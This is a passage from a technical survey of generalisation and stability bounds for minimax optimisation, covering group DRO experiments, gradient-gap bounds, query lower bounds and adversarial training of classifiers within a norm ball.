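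Sagawa and colleagues tested plain group DRO, without a penalty on q, on Waterbirds (the bird dataset described above), CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are common in the contradictions, and the rarest group is sentences that follow despite a negation, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples. They used ResNet-50 for the images and BERT, a 2018 language model, for the text.

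The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

| Dataset | Regularisation | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data | Ordinary training, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 76.9 | 60.0 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 97.5 | 84.6 | 21.3 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 74.2 | 86.0 | 6.7 |
| CelebA | Standard | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 93.4 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
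| CelebA | Early stopping | 85.1 | 88.3 | 25.0 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.0 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 83.3 | 77.7 | 66.0 |

With standard settings, group DRO fitted almost every training example in every group but failed on the worst group of the test data. On CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy for the worst group was 59 percentage points. The method did little or no better than ordinary training on CelebA and MultiNLI. Once the loss is close to 0 in every group, the adversary can barely increase the objective by shifting weight between groups. The quadratic penalty would not have helped, because the best weights are uniform for every λ when the group losses are equal.

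A much stronger penalty on the network's weights, or stopping after a few passes over the data, prevented this perfect fit. The CelebA gap fell to 7 points with the weight penalty, and with early stopping the test accuracy was 3 points above the training accuracy. A stronger weight penalty did not help BERT. But group DRO with early stopping had modestly lower average accuracy than ordinary training with standard settings: 93.2% against 97.3% on Waterbirds, 91.8% against 94.8% on CelebA, and 81.4% against 82.5% on MultiNLI.

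Regularisation without the adversary lowered worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with early stopping had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training data and 6.7% on the test data. The gap was small, but the model fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

These results agree with the stability bounds, but only qualitatively, because Sagawa and colleagues did not measure ε. Early stopping limits T, and a strong weight penalty pulls two runs on slightly different samples back together, so both should lower ε. The bound with the factor 1 + κ does not apply without a penalty on q, because κ is then infinite.

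The gap also varied between groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong weight penalty, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. The adversary then shifts weight towards small groups even when their training loss is low. The term is a heuristic in the form of a uniform convergence bound, and it does not account for how the gap depends on the model.

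## Bounds on gradients for nonconvex models

The bound on the robust risk in the previous section includes the optimisation error R_S(w) − min R_S, which no efficient method can in general keep small when the objective is nonconvex in w. Optimisation theory guarantees only a small gradient ‖∇R_S(w)‖ on the sample. In *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues study when the gradient of the population robust risk R is also small. They prove that, for a shared adversary, the two gradients differ by at most order κ√(d/n) at every model, up to logarithmic factors. For a large network, this bound is small only when the sample is enormous, and a single pass over fresh data reaches the same accuracy with far fewer examples.

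### How the population gradient splits

By the triangle inequality,

E‖∇R(w)‖ ≤ E‖∇R_S(w)‖ + E‖∇R(w) − ∇R_S(w)‖.

The first term is the optimisation error, which depends on how well the algorithm solves the training problem. The second is the generalisation error of the gradient, or gradient gap. If w must stay in a set W, a minimum on the edge of W can have a nonzero gradient. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replace ∇R(w) with M·(w − Π(w − ∇R(w)/M)), where M = L(1 + κ) and Π maps a point to the nearest point of W. Since Π never increases the distance between two points, any bound on the gradient gap also bounds the gap for this replacement.

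The gradient gap can be much larger than the gap in value. In the previous section's example, f = v(w − z) − (μ/2)v², z is +1 or −1 and training returns the sample average z̄. With n = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, the gap in value was 0.0005. The population gradient at the trained model is z̄/μ, with an average size of 0.80/(μ√n) = 0.08. Near a minimum, the risk grows with the square of the distance, while the gradient grows in proportion to the distance. The distance here is of order 1/√n, so the gap in value falls like 1/n and the gradient gap like 1/√n.

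Conversely, a small gradient does not guarantee a low risk. The two-weight network of the first section, with loss (ab − 1)², has zero gradient at a = b = 0, where its loss is 1, although the minimum loss is 0. A small bound on ‖∇R(w)‖ shows that training has found an approximately stationary point of R, but that point may be a saddle or a poor local minimum.

### The gap at one model

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that, for every example, f is L-smooth, is μ-strongly concave in v, and has a gradient of norm at most G. They also assume that w and v stay in bounded convex sets. They do not need the maximal loss to be bounded, because adding a constant to the loss on one example changes no gradient.

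Fix a model w before drawing the sample. Let v⋆ be the adversary's best answer to w on the population and v_S its best answer on the sample. By Danskin's theorem, ∇R(w) = ∇_w F(w, v⋆) and ∇R_S(w) = ∇_w F_S(w, v_S), so the gradient gap is at most

‖∇_w F(w, v⋆) − ∇_w F_S(w, v⋆)‖ + ‖∇_w F_S(w, v⋆) − ∇_w F_S(w, v_S)‖.

The first part is the difference between an average of n independent gradients and its mean, and its expected norm is at most G/√n. Ordinary minimisation has only this part. The second part arises because the adversary's maximiser on the sample, v_S, differs from its population maximiser, v⋆, and smoothness bounds this part by L‖v_S − v⋆‖.

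The argument that made v⋆ Lipschitz in w also bounds this distance, with F and F_S in the roles of the two models. It gives

μ‖v_S − v⋆‖² ≤ ⟨v_S − v⋆, ξ⟩, with ξ = ∇_v F_S(w, v⋆) − ∇_v F(w, v⋆).

Hence ‖v_S − v⋆‖ ≤ ‖ξ‖/μ. The vector ξ is again the error of an average of n gradients, so the expected distance is at most G/(μ√n), and together the two parts give

E‖∇R(w) − ∇R_S(w)‖ ≤ (1 + κ)G/√n.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues give this inequality for ‖v_S − v⋆‖ as a lemma in their appendix. Their proof of the uniform bound is longer and has a factor of √8 where the proof here has 1. The factor κ is needed, because in the example above v_S and v⋆ differ by z̄/μ and the gradient gap is exactly that large.

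### From one model to all models

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality and a finite net of models, like the grid in the first section, to extend the bound to all models at once.

Replacing one example changes the gradients of F_S by at most 2G/n. By the same argument as before, v_S then moves by at most 2G/(μn), and ∇R_S(w) changes by at most 2G(1 + κ)/n. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies with the same constants as for an average of n numbers, and the gap at a fixed model exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most

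exp( −n·t² / (2G²(1 + κ)²) ).

If W has diameter D, a net of N ≤ (1 + 2D/r)^d models comes within r of every model in W. Both ∇R and ∇R_S are Lipschitz with constant L(1 + κ), so the gap at any model differs from the gap at the nearest net point by at most 2L(1 + κ)r. With r = G/(2L√n) this is (1 + κ)G/√n, no more than the bound at a single model. The expected maximum over the N net points adds a factor of order √(ln N), and the result is

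E[ max_w ‖∇R(w) − ∇R_S(w)‖ ] ≤ (1 + κ)·(G/√n)·( 2 + √(2d·ln(1 + 4LD√n/G)) ).

Up to logarithms this is κG√(d/n). To push it below a target ε, one needs

n of order d·κ²·G²/ε².

For d = 10⁶, κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and G = 1, this is 10¹⁰ examples, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Including them as in the displayed bound, with L = D = 1, gives 3.6 × 10¹¹. Ordinary nonconvex minimisation needs on the order of d/ε² examples, so the shared adversary increases the requirement by a factor of κ².

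A per-example adversary requires far fewer examples. R_S is then an average of the maximal losses φ(w; z_i), whose gradients have norm at most G, and there is no shared maximiser v_S that depends on the whole sample. The gap at a fixed model is therefore at most G/√n. The net still requires strong concavity, which makes ∇φ Lipschitz, but κ appears only inside the logarithm. For the adversary of Sinha and colleagues, with a penalty large enough to ensure strong concavity, d/ε² = 10⁸ examples are enough in the same numerical case.

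Because the bound holds for every model, it holds for whichever model a training algorithm returns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that this covers fast methods such as Catalyst-SVRG and SREDA, which have so far been too complicated for a stability analysis. But covering every model adds a factor of √d to the bound. Some minimisation problems, such as generalised linear models, have uniform bounds without this factor, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether any minimax problems do too.

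### Stability of gradients

A stability argument removes d here as it did for function values. Call an algorithm A δ-stable in gradients if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and for every z,

E‖∇f(w, v⋆(w); z) − ∇f(w′, v⋆(w′); z)‖² ≤ δ², where w = A(S) and w′ = A(S′).

The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. For strongly concave problems, Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that

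E‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇R_S(A(S))‖ ≤ (1 + κ)(4δ + G/√n).

The proof splits the gap into the same two parts, but at the trained model, which depends on the sample. It treats the pair (w, v⋆(w)) as the output of the algorithm and applies Yunwen Lei's 2022 theorem for minimisation, which bounds the error of the sample gradient at this pair by 4δ + G/√n. The error in ∇_w contributes this amount once. The error in ∇_v moves v_S away from v⋆, which contributes κ times this amount.

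The term G/√n remains even for an algorithm that ignores its data and has δ = 0. It remains because the bound is on the average length of the gradient error, and lengths are never negative, so they cannot cancel the way positive and negative errors in the value of the risk do.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues apply the theorem to sampling-determined algorithms, such as SGDA, whose output depends only on the examples they draw. In T draws, such an algorithm picks the replaced example with probability at most T/n, in which case the gradients differ by at most 2G. So δ is at most 2G√(T/n), and the gradient gap is of order κ(√(T/n) + 1/√n).

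A direct count improves this rate. Given the positions drawn, the other examples are independent of the trained model, so their total contribution to the error is at most G/√n on average. The drawn examples make up at most a fraction T/n of the sample and contribute at most 2GT/n. Hence

expected gradient gap ≤ (1 + κ)(2GT/n + G/√n).

When T is a hundredth of n, the term in T is 0.02G instead of 0.8G. Either way, the bound is useful only for less than one pass over the data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note this limitation in the preprint of their paper.

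For SGDA with step sizes c/t and r²c/t, they obtain a gap of order

κ^(2−a)·(T^a/n + 1/√n), with a = (r + 1)cL/((r + 1)cL + 1).

This is the exponent a from the stability bound of Farnia and Ozdaglar, and small steps again allow several passes over the data. However, the published proof is flawed because it bounds the average change in the gradient, whereas δ is a root mean square. A change of 2G that occurs with probability t₀/n has an average of 2Gt₀/n but a much larger root mean square of 2G√(t₀/n). The rate may still be correct, since the direct count above avoids a similar loss, but it needs a finer proof.

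### When the adversary's problem is only concave

With μ = 0 the robust risk can have kinks, and ∇R need not exist. The usual substitute is the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of R:

R̃(w) = min_u { R(u) + L‖u − w‖² }.

Because f is smooth, R never curves downwards by more than L, so the function in braces is strongly convex in u and has a single minimiser û. The gradient of the envelope is 2L(w − û). If this gradient is small, w is close to a point û at which R is nearly stationary. For R(w) = |w| and L = 1, the envelope is w² for |w| ≤ ½. At w = 0.01 the envelope has gradient 0.02, although |w| has slope 1 there.

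Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare the envelopes of R and R_S by subtracting (ν/2)‖v‖² from the objective, which makes it strongly concave with constant ν. The penalty exists only in the proof. It has two effects:

- It distorts the problem. If ‖v‖ is at most C, it lowers R by at most νC²/2. The minimiser û then moves by at most about C√(ν/L), and the gradient of the envelope by at most about 2C√(Lν).
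- It limits the sampling error. The problem in u and v is now strongly convex with constant L and strongly concave with constant ν. For a fixed w, its solution û moves by order G/√(Lνn) when the sample replaces the population, so the gradient of the envelope moves by order G√(L/(νn)). Covering all models multiplies this by √d, up to logarithms.

A small ν reduces the distortion but increases the sampling error. The two balance at ν = (G/C)·√(d/n), which gives

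gradient gap of order √(LGC)·(d/n)^(1/4).

The sample size for accuracy ε is therefore of order d/ε⁴. The penalised problem has condition number L/ν, but the envelope's sampling error contains only the factor √(L/ν). Substituting L/ν for κ in the earlier bound κ√(d/n) would give the slower rate (d/n)^(1/6).

The bound for strongly concave problems, dκ²/ε², requires fewer examples than d/ε⁴ only when κ is below 1/ε. For d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, both are 10¹⁰ at κ = 10. Strong concavity with a very small μ therefore doesn't improve these uniform bounds, although the comparison is inexact because the two cases use slightly different gradients.

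Zhang, Hu and colleagues left open whether a better analysis could improve the rate. A small example shows that the exponent of n cannot improve without further assumptions. Let f = (aw + z)v, with v between −1 and 1, z equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a = √2·n^(−1/4). Then R(w) = a|w| and R_S(w) = |aw + z̄|, so training returns w = −z̄/a. With L = 1, the envelope of R_S has gradient 0 there, while the gradient of the envelope of R has size equal to the smaller of a and 2|z̄|/a, which averages about 0.89·n^(−1/4). The problem changes with n, but G, L and the limits on w and v can stay fixed, so no bound that depends only on these and n can decrease faster than n^(−1/4).

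Stability also gives dimension-free bounds in this case, but they converge very slowly. If replacing one example moves the trained model by at most δ in root mean square, the bound on the gap is of order δ^(1/6) + n^(−1/8), so halving the second term takes 256 times as much data.

### Sharper bounds near the best model

The uniform bound is the same for every w, however close it is to the model w⋆ with the lowest robust risk. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Towards Sharper Risk Bounds for Minimax Problems*, replace it by a bound that tightens as w approaches w⋆. With high probability, for all w at once, the gradient gap is at most of order

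κ·√(V_v/n) + √(V_w/n) + L(1 + κ)²·‖w − w⋆‖·√(d/n),

up to logarithms and smaller terms. V_v and V_w are the average squared lengths of ∇_v f and ∇_w f at w⋆ and the adversary's best answer to it.

The dimension appears only in the last term. At w⋆, the proof needs no net because it involves only one model. Elsewhere, smoothness limits how much each example's gradient can differ from its value at w⋆, so the additional sampling error is proportional to the distance from w⋆. Zhu and colleagues bound this error with generic chaining, which combines nets of many sizes.

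They also replace the limit G with a Bernstein condition, which restricts how heavy the gradient's tails are at w⋆ and the corresponding maximiser v. Because the sets for w and v are still bounded and f is still smooth, the gradient's norm elsewhere can exceed its norm at that point by only a limited amount. The relaxation therefore helps mainly when some data examples produce very large gradients.

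The localised bound contains κ² where the uniform bound contains κ. Ignoring numerical constants, its dimension-dependent term is smaller than the uniform bound's only if ‖w − w⋆‖ is below G/(L(1 + κ)), which is 0.09 for G = L = 1 and κ = 10. Nonconvex training may end much further from w⋆. When the distance is of order 1/√n, only the last term of the localised bound is O(√d/n), although Zhu and colleagues describe the whole result this way. The first two terms remain of order 1/√n unless the gradients at w⋆ are close to zero on almost every example.

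A Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on the robust risk removes d from the bound once n is large enough. A heuristic version of the argument shows why. Suppose that w⋆ is the only minimum and that ‖w − w⋆‖ ≤ ‖∇R(w)‖/m for some m > 0, which such a condition implies. The last term is then a multiple of ‖∇R(w)‖. When n exceeds order dκ⁴L²/m², the factor is below ½, so we can move the term to the left side of the inequality. The dimension still determines how large n must be. For d = 10⁶ and κ = 10, the threshold is at least of order 10⁸, because m cannot exceed the smoothness constant L(1 + κ), and it is of order 10¹⁰ when m = L.

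Zhu and colleagues obtain an excess robust risk of order 1/n², compared with 1/n in earlier work, if the lowest population risk is also small. A smooth nonnegative loss has a small gradient wherever its value is small, so V_v and V_w are then close to zero. For the lowest population risk to be small, some model must be accurate against the adversary on almost all new data. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues was far from this, with 46% accuracy under attack.

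### One pass over fresh data

An algorithm that uses each example only once needs no separate generalisation argument. Each gradient comes from an example independent of the current w and v, so its expected value is the gradient of F, and the algorithm is solving the population problem directly. The number of examples equals the number of gradient evaluations, for which convergence theory gives a bound that does not involve d.

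Let Δ be the difference between the robust risk at the start and its infimum, and let σ² bound the variance of a single gradient. The best known methods, SAPD+ and SPDE, find a point with gradient ε from order κLΔσ²/ε⁴ examples when ε is small. Plain SGDA with unequal step sizes has a guarantee of order κ³/ε⁴. With all other constants set to 1, d = 10⁶, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the counts are:

| Method of proof | Order of n | Examples |
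|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound, shared adversary | dκ²/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Uniform bound, per-example adversary | d/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Uniform bound, μ = 0 | d/ε⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| One pass, SGDA | κ³/ε⁴ | 10⁷ |
| One pass, best methods | κ/ε⁴ | 10⁵ |
| One pass, μ = 0 | 1/ε⁶ | 10⁶ |

For a shared adversary, the uniform bound requires dκε² times as many examples as the best one-pass method, which is 100,000 times as many here. It requires fewer examples only when the model is small or the target accuracy is very high. At κ = 10 and ε = 0.001, for instance, the model must have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

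These sample sizes are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so they do not establish that training for many passes generalises badly. The factor d is not a property of the learning problem, because a user with 10¹⁰ stored examples could run a one-pass method on the first 10⁵ and stop. The uniform bound requires the larger number because it must hold for every algorithm, even one that searches for a model whose gradient is small on the sample but large on the population.

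### Lower bounds on gradient queries

The one-pass rate κ/ε⁴ is the best possible for a broad class of methods. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026) prove a lower bound of order κLΔσ²/ε⁴ on the number of stochastic gradients for small ε, improving on a 2021 bound that had κ^(1/3) in place of κ. They credit Zhou (2026) with an independent proof of the same rate. The lower bound falls to order κ^(3/2)/ε³ for small ε if the noisy gradients are also smooth on average and the algorithm can evaluate the same example at several points within a round. VR-SPDE, a variant of SPDE, matches this lower rate.

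The proof starts from a function H that is known to be hard for nonconvex minimisation, and places it in the adversary's variable:

f(w, v) = αH(βv) − (b/2)‖v − γw‖².

The quadratic term ties v to w and, with suitable constants, makes f strongly concave in v. A small gradient of the primal function at w then implies a small gradient of H at βγw. H is a chain of coordinates, and its gradient stays large until the algorithm reaches the last one. Each exact gradient reveals at most the next coordinate, and each noisy gradient reveals it only with small probability.

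Zhang, Wu and Yang restrict the algorithm to coordinates that earlier gradients have revealed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, remove this restriction and allow any randomised algorithm. Their construction has about LΔ/ε² stages, and each query reveals the next stage with probability of order ε²/(κσ²). In the numerical case above, this gives about 1,000 queries for each of 100 stages, or 10⁵ in total. They also show that a further κ²σ²/ε² queries are necessary, and this term is the larger one when LΔ/ε² is below κ. Their algorithm matches the sum of the two terms up to logarithms. An automated research system based on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work on this paper. The human authors reviewed the claims and take responsibility for them, but do not plan to submit the paper to a journal or conference.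 Its additional results therefore deserve more caution than the rate κ/ε⁴, which it shares with the other proofs.

For μ = 0, *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that making the gradient of the Moreau envelope small requires at least order 1/ε⁶ stochastic gradients, or order 1/ε³ exact ones. SAPD+ attains the stochastic rate. The penalty argument makes these exponents plausible. A penalty with ν of order ε² distorts the gradient by order ε and gives κ of order 1/ε², which turns κ/ε⁴ into 1/ε⁶. But the lower bounds for strongly concave problems do not carry over by letting μ go to 0, because the adversary's best answers in those constructions may then leave the bounded set V. According to *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction in Nonconvex–Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026), the 1/ε⁶ lower bound holds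 even for algorithms that can evaluate the same example at several points.

### Why a query limit is not a sample limit

All these lower bounds are on the number of gradient queries, and each query or round of queries uses fresh randomness. In Zhang, Wu and Yang's model, the algorithm cannot return to an earlier random draw in a later round. With a stored dataset, however, an algorithm can evaluate the gradient of the same example at any number of points, so n examples can be enough for far more than n queries.

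In the chain, reusing stored examples can require far fewer examples than drawing fresh ones. Suppose each example has its own fixed coin toss, and an example with heads reveals the next coordinate wherever the algorithm evaluates it. If the probability of heads is 1 in 1,000, a few thousand stored examples almost certainly include one with heads, and the algorithm can use that example at each of the 100 stages. With fresh draws, it needs a new example with heads at every stage, which takes about 100,000 examples in total.

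A lower bound on the sample size requires a statistical argument. In the example f = v(w − z) − (μ/2)v², suppose the mean of z is unknown. Near the minimum, the size of the population gradient is the distance from w to that mean, divided by μ. Getting the gradient below ε therefore requires estimating the mean to within με, and no method can guarantee this from fewer than order 1/(με)² examples, however often it evaluates them. Since κ is close to 1/μ here, the lower bound is of order κ²/ε², or 10⁴ in the numerical case. In the worst case, the best algorithm needs a sample size between this bound and the one-pass bound, which is of order κ/ε⁴ when ε is small.

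### Objectives without global smoothness

Most of these results assume one smoothness constant L for all w and v. On bounded sets a twice continuously differentiable objective always has such a constant, but it may be so large that the bounds become useless. Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization beyond Lipschitz Smoothness*, let the constant grow with the gradient. For nearby points p = (w, v) and p′ = (w′, v′), they assume

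‖∇_w F(p) − ∇_w F(p′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇_w F(p)‖)·‖p − p′‖,

and a similar condition for ∇_v F. The function e^w satisfies a condition of this kind although its curvature has no upper limit, because its curvature equals its slope.

The adversary's best response remains a Lipschitz function of the model among nearby models. If v is unconstrained, ∇_v F is zero at the best response, so the term that grows with this gradient vanishes where the proof uses it. For a bounded set V, Gao and Liu also assume that the gradient is bounded by a constant.

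Their algorithm updates v by gradient ascent and moves w a fixed distance in the direction of a running average of gradients. The fixed step length prevents a very large gradient from moving w into a region where the function has much higher curvature. With failure probability q, the algorithm needs order ln(1/(εq))/ε⁴ stochastic gradients, whereas the earlier guarantee of Xian and co-workers required order 1/(q⁴ε⁴), where the factor 1/q⁴ is 10⁸ at q = 0.01. The theorem also requires bounded noise in ∇_w F and an initial v close to the maximiser. It bounds the population gradient for a single pass in which every example is fresh, but does not bound the gradient gap after repeated passes over a fixed sample.

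## Adversarial training within a norm ball

Most adversarial training puts no price on perturbations. The adversary may make any change v up to a fixed size ρ and none beyond it, as in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, so the maximal loss on an example is

φ(w; z) = max_{‖v‖ ≤ ρ} loss(w; x + v, y).

For images, the norm is usually the largest change to any pixel, written ‖v‖_∞. A common radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, where 1 is the full range of brightness. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss and then projects the image back into the ball.

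Without a penalty, any strong concavity in v must come from the loss itself. It is absent even for a linear classifier, whose maximal loss is not differentiable everywhere. The known stability bounds then contain a term that does not shrink as the sample size grows.

### Kinks in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with label y = ±1, margin m = y⟨w, x⟩ and logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), a perturbation v changes the margin by y⟨w, v⟩. The loss is therefore constant as v moves perpendicular to w and curves upwards as v moves along w. This makes it convex in v, so it is not strongly concave in v for any w.

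The adversary lowers the margin as far as it can. Under a limit on each pixel it picks v = −yρ·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ρ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

φ(w; z) = ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩ + ρ‖w‖₁)).

This function has a kink wherever a weight passes through zero. With a single weight, its slope is −½(yx + ρ) just left of w = 0 and −½(yx − ρ) just right of it. The slope jumps by ρ because the adversary's choice switches from one end of its range to the other.

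If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of v instead, the margin falls by ρ‖w‖₂ and the only kink is at w = 0. The loss is no more concave in v than before, but because the ball is round, only one perturbation maximises the loss, −yρw/‖w‖₂, and it varies continuously with w. The per-pixel ball is a cube, so its maximiser jumps from corner to corner as w changes. Strong concavity is therefore sufficient for a smooth maximal loss but not necessary.

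Linear regression has a further set of kinks. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, give the maximal squared loss under a per-pixel limit, which one can write as

φ(w; z) = (|⟨w, x⟩ − y| + ρ‖w‖₁)².

The adversarial loss has a kink wherever the residual ⟨w, x⟩ − y is zero, because the adversary then gains equally from pushing the prediction up or down. A model that fits a training example exactly is at such a kink. Xing and colleagues therefore list overfitting as one source of nonsmoothness. Once the training loss is near zero, its gradient with respect to the input nearly vanishes, and the adversary has no preferred direction.

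### Is the loss strongly concave near a strong attack?

Some convergence proofs assume that the loss is strongly concave in the input. Xing and colleagues cite as examples the work of Sinha and colleagues, whose penalty creates the concavity, and *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), by Wang, Ma and co-workers. A weaker, local version of the assumption requires strong concavity only near the perturbations that a strong attack finds. Xiao, Fan and colleagues object in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* that the loss is not strongly concave in practice, but they report no measurement of its curvature.

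Two experiments from earlier sections show that the loss is not strongly concave over the whole ball. When Sinha and colleagues halved their usual penalty weight, the penalised loss was not strongly concave for more than 10% of the training images. At that weight the penalty curved downwards by about 0.37, so at those images the loss must have curved upwards by at least as much in some direction. This experiment did not test the region around a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues found many distant local maxima, which a loss that was strongly concave over the whole ball could not have, but their result leaves open whether the loss curves downwards around each maximum.

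The local claim fails at small scales for ReLU networks. Such a network is linear in its input within each of many small regions, and cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs, so the loss is convex in v within each region. Any concavity must come from the boundaries between regions.

Smooth activations allow some downward curvature, but they don't make it easier to get downward curvature in every direction, as strong concavity requires. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and the classifier has ten outputs. Cross-entropy is convex in those outputs, so its curvature can only bend the loss upwards, and it does so in at most nine input directions. The network's own curvature would have to outweigh this upward bending and also bend the loss downwards in all the other directions.

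Even if the local claim were true, φ could have kinks. Suppose the loss has two separate peaks in v, with heights 1 + w and 1 − w, and is strongly concave near each. The maximal loss is then φ(w) = 1 + |w|, which has a kink at w = 0, where the adversary switches from one peak to the other. Local strong concavity makes each peak move smoothly with the model, but it does not prevent this switch.

### How far two training runs can drift apart

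Xing and colleagues analyse stability without concavity in v. They assume that the loss is convex in w with slope at most G, and extend Bassily and co-workers' 2020 result for nonsmooth losses to adversarial training. As in the section on gradient descent ascent, they compare two runs on samples that differ in one example. Both runs use a constant step size α, and δ is the distance between the two models.

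When both draw the same example, let g and g′ be the gradients of φ at the two models w and w′. The squared distance after the step is

δ² − 2α⟨g − g′, w − w′⟩ + α²‖g − g′‖² ≤ δ² + 4α²G².

Convexity makes the inner product nonnegative, and each gradient has length at most G. When the runs draw different examples, which happens with probability 1/n, the distance grows by at most 2αG. Adding up T steps gives

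E[δ_T] ≤ 2Gα√T + 4GαT/n,

and the expected generalisation gap is at most G times this. For a smooth convex loss, Hardt and colleagues have only a term of order GαT/n.

The √T term comes from the kinks, which can increase the distance between two models even when both take a step on the same example, as the section on gradient descent ascent showed for |w|. Once the runs have drawn the replaced example, every step can add to this distance, however large the sample is. It is the squares of these additions that sum, so the distance can grow as √T rather than T.

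Xing and colleagues also prove that this growth can occur. They construct a smooth ordinary loss for which adversarial training drives the two models apart by order

min{1, T/n}·α√T + αT/n.

The factor min{1, T/n} accounts for the steps before the replaced example is first sampled. A very small step size can keep both terms small. With T = n² and α = n^(−3/2), each term is of order 1/√n, and αT still grows with n, so training can converge. But for n = 50,000, this requires 2.5 billion steps of size 9 × 10⁻⁸, or 50,000 passes over the data. Xing and colleagues call this choice impractical.

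### Approximate smoothness

The bound with G does not depend on the radius ρ, so it does not approach the bound for ordinary training as the perturbations vanish. Xiao and colleagues correct this by measuring how large the kinks can be. They call φ η-approximately smooth if

‖∇φ(w₁; z) − ∇φ(w₂; z)‖ ≤ L‖w₁ − w₂‖ + η.

With η = 0 this is ordinary smoothness, and a positive η allows the gradient to jump by that amount.

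For a norm ball, η has a simple upper bound. The gradient of φ at a model is the gradient of the ordinary loss at that model's worst perturbation. The worst perturbations for w₁ and w₂ both lie in a ball of radius ρ, so they are at most 2ρ apart. If L_z limits the change in ∇_w loss per unit of change in the input, then

η = 2L_z·ρ

suffices. In the one-weight classifier above, L_z is ½ at w = 0, and the formula gives exactly the observed jump of ρ.

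For losses that are convex in w and step sizes up to 1/L, Xiao and colleagues obtain

expected gap ≤ GηαT + 2G²αT/n.

The first term now goes to zero as ρ does, but it grows like T instead of √T. The bound is therefore smaller than the one with 2G²α√T only when T is below roughly 4G²/η².

They also state a lower bound of order ηα√T + GαT/n on the distance between the two models, which leaves a gap between √T and T. An inequality from their own paper closes it. For convex φ they prove that

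⟨g − g′, w − w′⟩ ≥ (s − η)²/L, where s = ‖g − g′‖ ≥ η.

Substitute this into the squared distance above. Since α ≤ 1/L, one step adds at most α²(s² − 2(s − η)²), which is largest at s = 2η, where it equals 2α²η². If s is below η, the step adds at most α²η². So the squared distance never grows by more than 2α²η² when the runs share an example, and the earlier summation gives

E[δ_T] ≤ √2·ηα√T + 2Gα√(T/n) + 4GαT/n.

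For T ≥ n this matches the order of the lower bound. The table compares the resulting bounds on the gap for G = 1, α = 0.001, n = 50,000 and T = 500,000:

| Bound, convex in w | Part that stays as n grows, η = 0.1 | Same part, η = 0.001 | Part that shrinks with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kinks | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Xing and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Both arguments combined | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

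The combined bound also changes the advice about step sizes. Making the steps 100 times smaller and taking 100 times as many leaves αT unchanged but divides α√T by 10. For convex losses, the damage from kinks therefore grows with both the step size and the number of steps.

In the construction behind the lower bound, the loss on every ordinary example is η times the largest coordinate of w above a tiny threshold, or 0 if none exceeds it. Both runs start at w = 0, and the run with only ordinary examples stays there. In the other run, the replaced example pushes T coordinates just over the threshold, and each later step lowers a different one of them by about ηα. After T steps, the models differ by about ηα in each of T coordinates, so the distance between them is about ηα√T.

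Xiao and colleagues state this result for stochastic gradient descent, but their proof uses steps on the full sample. The result bounds the distance between models, and two distant models can have the same robust risk, so it does not prove that the generalisation gap grows at this rate.

Neural networks are nonconvex in w, so the inner product can be negative and the √T argument fails. For step sizes c/t and a maximal loss between 0 and 1, the proof from the section on gradient descent ascent still works with an extra ηc/t at every step. Ignoring the difference between n and n − 1, the result is

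expected gap ≤ t₀/n + ((2G²/n + Gη)/L)·(T/t₀)^(cL),

where t₀ is at most n. Bounding the maximal loss does not help with the term in η, which stays above Gη/L at any sample size once T exceeds n.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* refines the convex bound for a single pass over the data. In the part that shrinks with n, it replaces one factor of G with quantities that depend on the data, such as the variance of the gradients and the robust risk at the starting point, but it keeps the term GηαT.

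### Removing the kinks

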